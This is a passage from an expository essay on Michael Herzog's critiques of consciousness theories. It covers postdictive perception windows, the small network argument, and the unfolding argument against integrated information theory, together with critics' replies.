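In their 2020 review *All in Good Time*, Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig extended the argument to other long-lasting postdictive effects, in which a later event changes how people perceive an earlier one. The philosopher Matthias Michel (2020) points out that shorter effects, of up to 150 milliseconds, are not very surprising, since signals need 50 or 60 milliseconds to travel from the retina to the visual cortex. A delay of 400 milliseconds is harder to explain by transmission time.

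### Is the percept discrete, or only late?

Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues (*In the interest of saving time*, 2018) accept that perception lags behind events but deny that it comes in steps. A window that slides forward continuously could also combine earlier and later events.

They also raise a dilemma about colour phi. Suppose a single brain state represents the disk's whole journey. Then either people do not really experience the disk in one place after another, or their experience changes while the brain state stays the same, which would mean that the brain does not determine experience. If the brain instead enters a new state for each position of the disk, it must switch very quickly. Using recordings from a monkey's primary visual cortex, Fekete and colleagues estimated that the cortex could produce distinct steps at 2 switches per second, but that at 20 per second the steps would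 blur into a smooth response.

Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) reply in *Building perception block by block* by applying a sliding window to two disks that people see as one moving disk. At first the window contains only the first disk, so people should see it standing still. Then it contains both, so they should see motion. Finally it contains only the second, so they should see that one standing still too. But people see only a moving disk.

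Doerig and colleagues respond to the dilemma by saying that one brain state can represent a whole movement, just as a motion detector's output does, so the brain doesn't need to switch 20 times a second. They accept that, as a consequence, the experience of motion only seems to extend in time. This brings them close to illusionism, the view that conscious experiences lack the special qualities they seem to have.

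The reply works against a rigid sliding window. It is less effective against the smoothing models that Fekete and colleagues also cite, which use what comes just after an event to estimate what happened and can vary how long they wait. It also doesn't separately answer their point that people perceive many things at once, and that if each has its own schedule, the overlapping updates might add up to something practically continuous. The metacontrast experiments are good evidence that the brain *integrates* offsets in separate windows. They support discrete *experience* only if nothing about the stream becomes conscious until its window closes, which no one has measured directly. Peter White, a critic of discrete perception quoted in *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism*, doubts that it is even clear what evidence would count.

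### What determines the length of a window?

If these windows exist, something must determine when they open and close. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2023), in *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence*, found that a window's length depends on how much the brain has to process, not on how strong the evidence for an offset is. This fits the idea that a window closes when the brain has made sense of the scene, and counts against the idea that it closes simply when the evidence reaches a threshold. In another 2023 study, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci found that alpha activity (a brain rhythm of about ten cycles per second) before the display began also affected how the brain integrated offsets.

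In *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024) showed viewers a ring during the stream, and the offsets still combined. A gap in the stream stopped them from combining but did not end the window.

The gap result complicates the 2019 account, in which offsets within a window always combine. If two offsets can share a window and stay separate, a failure to combine no longer proves that a boundary lies between them. The 2019 streams had no gaps, so the original interpretation may still be right, but researchers now need another way to tell where a window ends. All of these tests come from Herzog's own laboratory.

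### A problem for recurrent processing theory

The long delay also bears on Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory (RPT), according to which feedback processing in the brain is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. When someone looks at a face, signals first travel forward to cells that respond to faces. Those cells then send signals back to areas that represent shape and colour. According to RPT, this feedback makes the person conscious of the face. It usually occurs 100 to 150 milliseconds after the face appears. Supporters point out that masks and magnetic pulses can make a stimulus invisible when delivered at about the time they should interrupt the feedback, although both effects have other possible explanations.

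In *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, Michel and Doerig argue that this is too early. People easily see the offset of a central vernier when only straight lines follow, so it must be strong enough to trigger feedback. An opposite offset 400 milliseconds later cannot undo feedback that has already happened. Yet when that later offset appears, people do not report seeing the central one, even when they know about it and try to see it.

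A defender of RPT could say that people did see it, but that the combined percept replaced it before they could report it. Michel and Doerig answer that Lamme himself relies on such reports. He treats a masked stimulus as unconscious because an attentive observer, ready to press a button, does not report it. If people in those conditions can see things they cannot report, the masking experiments no longer support RPT either.

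This is a serious problem for Lamme, but it depends on Michel and Doerig's assumption that the central vernier triggers the relevant kind of feedback in these displays. They do not cite a recording that shows this. They also acknowledge that a 400-millisecond delay may be hard to explain with theories on which consciousness requires activity across the whole brain, since supporters of one such theory expect conscious access at around 300 milliseconds.

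### The small network argument

Herzog's earlier objection to RPT doesn't depend on timing. In *Consciousness & the small network argument* (2007), Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner start with a property that is enough for consciousness according to some theory, then describe a tiny network that has it. If the network isn't conscious, the property isn't enough.

Two neurons that send signals to each other would satisfy RPT. They form a recurrent network, and if recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, they are conscious. Three interconnected neurons firing in step would satisfy a theory based on synchrony. A thermostat, with one unit to sense the temperature and another to switch the heater on and off, would satisfy a theory based on a loop between perception and action.

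Other theories need slightly more neurons. Stephen Grossberg and John Taylor proposed models in which neurons compete until one wins, and the winner and its inputs then keep each other active in a state called resonance. Herzog and colleagues build this with seven neurons: three that compete, three that provide input and one that controls how closely an input has to match. The argument doesn't refute Grossberg, who deliberately claimed only that all conscious states are resonant, not that all resonant states are conscious.

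Adding neurons does not by itself make a network more conscious. Herzog and colleagues see no reason why a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, should be any more conscious than a chain of three. Adding cognition doesn't obviously make a network more conscious either, since a pocket calculator finds square roots faster than most people and is presumably not conscious. A small network can also have a simple form of attention, through one extra input from a second group of cells.

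A natural response is that the connections must be complex in the right way. In 1998 Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure based on groups of neurons that interact strongly among themselves, weakly with the rest, and have many possible states. Herzog and colleagues meet these criteria with nine neurons in three groups of three. The connections between the groups can be weakened to make each group as distinct as required.

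They describe each neuron's state by p binary digits, which gives 2ᵖ possible states. The three neurons in a group settle each digit by majority vote. The first digit takes 100 milliseconds and each later digit takes half as long as the one before, so the total is 200(1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds. The neurons therefore agree on every digit in under 200 milliseconds, however large p is.

This example is less convincing than the others. With ten digits, each neuron needs 1,024 distinguishable states, and the last vote takes about 0.2 milliseconds, less than a nerve impulse. The network has few neurons, but much of the complexity is now inside them. Tononi and Edelman could reasonably say that the network isn't small in the sense that matters.

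The argument also relies on the intuition that such networks are not conscious. Defenders of theories like RPT can reply that their theories describe the difference between conscious and unconscious processing in a brain that already meets certain background conditions. Michel and Doerig note that these defenders would not expect recurrent activity in a piece of tissue in a bottle to be conscious, and that working connections between the thalamus and the cortex may be necessary. Herzog and colleagues could accept this, because they agree that recurrence, attention and complexity are important and say only that something has to be added. A theorist who appeals to background conditions therefore still has to specify them and explain why two neurons cannot meet them.

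The other way is to accept that tiny networks are very slightly conscious, a view that Herzog and colleagues attribute to Lamme. In reply, they imagine connecting two conscious networks of three neurons each. The two consciousnesses might merge, remain separate, or be replaced by those of new groupings of neurons. Unless they merge, a brain could contain as many consciousnesses as it has loops, whereas people seem to have only one.

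This shows only that the view is incomplete. Not knowing how small consciousnesses would combine is no evidence that they don't exist. Tononi's later integrated information theory (IIT) includes a rule that among overlapping systems, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. The combination problem alone is therefore not enough to refute IIT.

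## Why does he reject leading theories of consciousness, and how do critics reply?

The small network argument relies on the intuition that a few neurons cannot be conscious, which a supporter of integrated information theory (IIT) can reject. In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Herzog, Doerig, Schurger and Hess raise an objection that doesn't need this intuition. They argue that no experiment can support a causal structure theory, on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever function the system computes. Their main target is IIT, but they also apply the argument to recurrent processing theory (RPT).

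### What phi measures

IIT begins with features that its supporters find in every experience. One is unity, as when a person sees the left and right halves of a scene as one experience. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) explains that IIT translates unity into a physical requirement that the parts of a conscious system influence each other in both directions. Phi measures how much the system depends on those connections.

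In a system of two units, A and B, each unit is either on or off, and at every step each copies the other's last state. If A is now on and B is off, then one step ago A was off and B was on. The pair's present state therefore identifies one of four possible earlier states, which is 2 bits of information. But A's present state gives no information about A's own earlier state, and the same is true of B. Both bits depend on the connections between the units, and phi is roughly the information the system loses when those connections are cut. A larger system can be cut in many ways. The formula uses the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection, and phi is the total loss at that cut, according to He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*.

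According to IIT, a system is conscious if its phi is above zero, and a higher phi means more consciousness. A feedforward network always has a phi of zero because its signals all run one way, so cutting everything that runs the other way loses nothing. For human brains, researchers use a practical substitute for phi. This measure is low in coma, intermediate in minimally conscious patients and highest in people who are awake. Supporters count this as evidence for IIT.

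### Unrolling a loop

The two units form a loop, since A affects B and B then affects A. Suppose an experimenter sets both units, lets the loop run for three steps and reads the result. If A starts on and B starts off, they swap states at each step and end with A off and B on.

The experimenter can get the same result without a loop by building a separate copy of each unit for every moment. The start and the three steps make four layers of two units each. Each A passes its state to the B in the next layer, and each B to the A in the next layer, so no signal returns to a unit it has left.

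| | Loop | Unrolled chain |
|---|---|---|
| Result when A starts on and B off | A off, B on | A off, B on |
| Number of units | 2 | 8 |
| Phi | Above zero | Zero |

The two systems agree for all four starting states. A longer run needs a longer chain, with 2,002 units for 1,000 steps. More generally, he and his colleagues prove that for any recurrent network and any chosen delay, a feedforward network with a phi of zero can give the same outputs at that delay. In their example, a recurrent network of four noisy units has a phi of 0.28 bits, while its feedforward counterpart has a phi of zero.

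Doerig and colleagues had relied on older theorems showing that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. They also noted that, in practice, engineers had used each kind to play Atari games at a superhuman level.

### The dilemma

The argument treats every experiment on consciousness as a function from inputs to outputs. The 2019 paper's first example is visual masking. A brief arrow becomes invisible when a second arrow follows at the right delay, yet people still respond faster to the second one if both point the same way. The arrows are the inputs, and the reports and key presses are the outputs. A magnetic pulse applied to the brain would be another input.

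Doerig and colleagues set out four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field depend on people's reports about their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they want to discover.

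A feedforward twin of a human observer would report seeing the first arrow in exactly the same conditions as the human. If supporters of IIT believe those reports, they have to give up the claim that consciousness requires a phi above zero. If they dismiss the reports, the claim becomes untestable, because no experiment could come out differently if it were false. Causal structure theories are therefore either false or outside science.

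The same reasoning applies to part of a brain. Suppose a surgeon replaces the areas that process sound with a feedforward implant that converts incoming nerve impulses into the same outgoing ones as the original tissue did. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the patient still enjoys the sound of rain and says so. According to a causal structure theory, the patient's hearing may no longer be conscious, but neither the patient nor anyone else could tell.

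A designer can also raise phi without changing the outputs. Split a feedforward network's function F into an early part a and a late part b. Then insert a recurrent device that has a high phi and computes an invertible function g, followed by a feedforward network that undoes g:

b(g⁻¹(g(a(x)))) = b(a(x)) = F(x)

The designer can make some devices of this kind with as high a phi as they want, and Tononi agrees. IIT also derives what a system experiences from its structure, so the designer could choose a device whose structure corresponds to the smell of ham. The system would then report seeing a cat when, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

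### Why brains have loops anyway

Herzog's group takes uncrowding as evidence that vision needs feedback. Despite appearances, this is compatible with premise 2, because it is a claim about brains that have to fit inside a skull and run on little energy, whereas premise 2 is about what is mathematically possible. Feedforward networks usually need many more neurons to do the same job as networks with feedback. Doerig and colleagues therefore expect waking brains to have a high phi, since integrating information efficiently is useful. Phi could then be a good sign of consciousness in people, and even the basis of a test for coma patients, without being what consciousness consists of.

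The argument also works when the two systems are the same size. Hanson and Walker designed two circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Both circuits use three bits and pass through eight matching internal states, but they label those states differently. With one set of labels, the bits influence each other in both directions and phi is above zero, while with the other, influence between bits runs one way, as it does between the wheels of an odometer, and phi is zero. The second circuit still has memory, since each bit stores its own value, but a supporter of IIT can't dismiss it as a larger imitation of the first.

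### Can first-person experience rescue IIT?

IIT's supporters knew about feedforward twins before 2019. In 2014, Tononi and his co-authors accepted that feedforward systems can do whatever recurrent ones do, and concluded that the twins would be unconscious. Doerig and colleagues call this conclusion circular, because only someone who already believes IIT has a reason to accept it.

Critics of the unfolding argument answer that people know about consciousness from their own case before they run any experiment. If an alert person looks straight at a bright, isolated object, nobody has to ask whether they see it, because anyone in their place would see it. These critics count a report as good evidence of experience only if the speaker is honest, the route from experience to speech is intact, and the speaker is similar enough to us. They say the feedforward twin fails the last condition. They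 would test theories on humans first, using brain recordings and first-person experience as well as behaviour, and would be much more cautious about systems unlike us.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that science can use experience only through something measurable, such as reports or brain activity. They also argue that IIT undermines itself. If the same reports can occur with any value of phi, including zero, then IIT implies that consciousness has no influence on what people say about it. Nobody could then trust what people say about experience, including the claims IIT starts from.

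The reply is convincing about the twin. Human wiring and human function always occur together, so human data can't show which of them matters in a system that has one without the other. Suppose a magnetic pulse interrupts feedback and a person stops seeing a target. The feedback may have been the experience, or it may have done a job that some other mechanism could do. Testing this would require installing a feedforward circuit that does the same job, but the person would then report seeing the target again whichever answer is right.

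Looking inside the system doesn't help with this either. He and colleagues calculate that recording one interior unit for about 17 trials would give odds of 20 to 1 on which of their two networks is present. This would identify the wiring but not show whether it matters, which is the point in dispute. Phi is also hard to measure from incomplete recordings. If one unit of a four-unit network goes unrecorded, networks whose phi differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical data.

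The charge that IIT makes consciousness powerless is weaker. Even if a machine can produce a report without experience, experience may still play a part in human reports, just as a match can start a fire even though lightning can too. So IIT could still be right about people. But experiments on people can't give its supporters a reason to deny consciousness to a system that does everything a person does.

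Doerig has since extended the argument to theories in which only living matter can be conscious, regardless of what information is processed. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) describe a blind patient who saw simple shapes or flashes when researchers stimulated electrodes in the visual part of the brain. The researchers know this only because the patient said so. Anyone who thinks the material matters would have to accept that such a patient might report percepts without having them, and would never be able to check.

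### Does the argument prove too much?

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem isn't specific to causal structure theories. They describe a test as a comparison between two things derived from the same data o: pred(o), the set of experiences the theory allows, and inf(o), the experience the experimenter infers from the person's report. The theory fails if inf(o) is not in pred(o).

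Kleiner and Hoel then replace the person with a system that gives the same reports but works differently inside, which they call a substitution. Unfolding is one example. The experience inferred from the reports stays the same, but the experience the theory predicts changes, so the theory fails. A theorist can avoid this by tying predictions strictly to reports, but then predictions and reports can never disagree, and the theory is unfalsifiable. Kleiner and Hoel blame the field's reliance on reports, not IIT.

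The 2019 paper exempts functionalist theories, on which consciousness depends on what a system does, from its argument. One is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of the brain at once. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward version in which each layer copies the information to the next and other networks can read it at any layer. They say this version performs the same broadcasting function with different wiring.

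Yet programs, like wiring, can differ without changing the output. Two programs can sort the same list by different procedures, and an observer who sees only the lists can't tell which one ran. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) extends the dilemma to functionalism by replacing a program with the shortest one that produces the same outputs. A theory that treats the two programs differently faces the same mismatch as IIT, and one that treats them alike seems to depend only on the outputs. An extreme substitute is a lookup table, which lists every possible input with its output and does no reasoning.

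Herzog and colleagues answer that if a workspace is defined by its function, the lookup table has one too. They add that no theorem shows that the same inputs and outputs can occur both with and without a workspace. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, also tries to prove that a broad class of functionalist theories has no substitutions. But Herzog and colleagues concede that the objection affects theories that identify consciousness with a particular non-functional process.

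Their answer about the lookup table creates a problem. If a table counts as a workspace merely because it gives the right outputs, the theory is close to behaviourism, which equates being conscious with acting conscious. If a workspace requires information to reach several internal processes, the table doesn't have one, and the theory again depends on something that can't be detected from behaviour. A functionalist needs a principled way to decide which internal steps belong to the function. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) uses a different criterion, under which a state that persists and gets overwritten can be part of the relevant organization. The loop of A and B has such a state, but its unrolled chain does not. The unfolding argument therefore supports functionalism less than the 2019 paper suggests.

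Another objection is to premise 2. Hoel cites a proof by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a feedforward network with fixed connections cannot replace every recurrent network that learns. Brains learn all the time, so this limits what a fixed network can imitate, though it matters less over a single trial of a masking experiment than over a lifetime.

By 2025 the dispute was about whether IIT is science at all. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, a *Nature Neuroscience* paper that Herzog co-authored with many others, argued that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and other supporters replied in the same journal that IIT begins with experience itself, while its critics begin with the functions that accompany it. The charge of untestability fits IIT's claim about feedforward twins better than it fits the theory's predictions about which parts of a human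 brain are active during an experience. Researchers have used such predictions to test IIT against global workspace theory.

### A checklist for theories

Herzog's broader complaint is that researchers can propose a theory of consciousness without meeting any agreed standard. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) applies a checklist to 13 influential theories. It does not define consciousness first, because there are already phenomena to explain: people wake up every morning, and visual masks make otherwise visible targets disappear.

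Their first criterion is that a theory must explain cases that have an unconscious alternative. In masking, the brain processes the target whether or not the person sees it, so a theory has to identify what differs between the two cases. A study of how meditation or LSD changes experience lacks this contrast, because the person is conscious throughout. Introspection lacks it too, since nobody can introspect on what they are unaware of. Explaining one such case isn't enough. A model with six neurons can reproduce binocular rivalry, in which a person shown a different image in each eye sees the two alternately, but that doesn't make it a model of consciousness.

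Herzog describes the other criteria in EPFL's *Consciousness is the solution to a problem we don’t yet know*, an interview about *Scientific Theories of Consciousness*, the 2026 book he wrote with Schurger and Doerig. A theory must not imply that very simple systems are conscious (the small network argument) or depend on one kind of wiring (the unfolding argument). It should also apply beyond humans and animals with particular brain structures. He says a theory based on the thalamus may have excellent experiments behind it but is hard to apply to the question of whether a robot or a honeybee could be conscious. The book surveys the main theories and argues that the field needs clearer criteria more than new theories.

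Johannes Fahrenfort and Simon van Gaal objected in a 2021 commentary that criteria should favor mechanisms that explain the data well, regardless of whether a different system could behave the same way. This is a fair complaint about the unfolding criterion. Someone who rejects the unfolding argument has no reason to accept a checklist that contains it, so the checklist can't be a neutral test of IIT. The demand for an unconscious alternative is much easier to defend, because without one an experimenter may be studying attention, memory or planning instead of consciousness.

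The criteria about small networks and other systems are also hard to satisfy together. A theory general enough to cover robots and honeybees may also cover a thermostat, and any condition added to exclude the thermostat may exclude the honeybee too. The checklist has no rule for when to stop adding conditions, so for now theorists can rely only on intuition.

### Function first

Herzog's own proposal is more a direction for research than a theory. He doubts that any single factor explains consciousness, because he knows of no single-factor theory in biology. Being alive requires metabolism, reproduction and senses, among other things, and he expects consciousness to depend on several factors too. He also thinks different kinds of system may realize consciousness in different ways, so he wants researchers to look for what conscious systems have in common before they look for one mechanism.

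Above all, he wants to know what consciousness is for. He says feathers make sense only once you know that they are for flying, and that consciousness is likewise "the solution to a problem we don't yet know". The example is imperfect, since some dinosaurs that could not fly also had feathers. A trait may have evolved for a different purpose than the one it serves now, and this could be true of consciousness too.

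Research in Herzog's own field makes it harder to find a function for consciousness. The 2020 paper cites experiments in which people process the meaning of words they do not consciously see, and in which expert chess players analyse positions unconsciously. The more the brain can do without consciousness, the fewer obvious functions are left for it. But such experiments could also help identify the function, because a task that people can do only when conscious of the stimulus would be a clue.

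Herzog thinks the answer would matter to doctors, who need to know how to bring people back from a coma and what anaesthesia does. He also says the ethics of abortion, animal rights and artificial intelligence all depend in some way on understanding when something is conscious.
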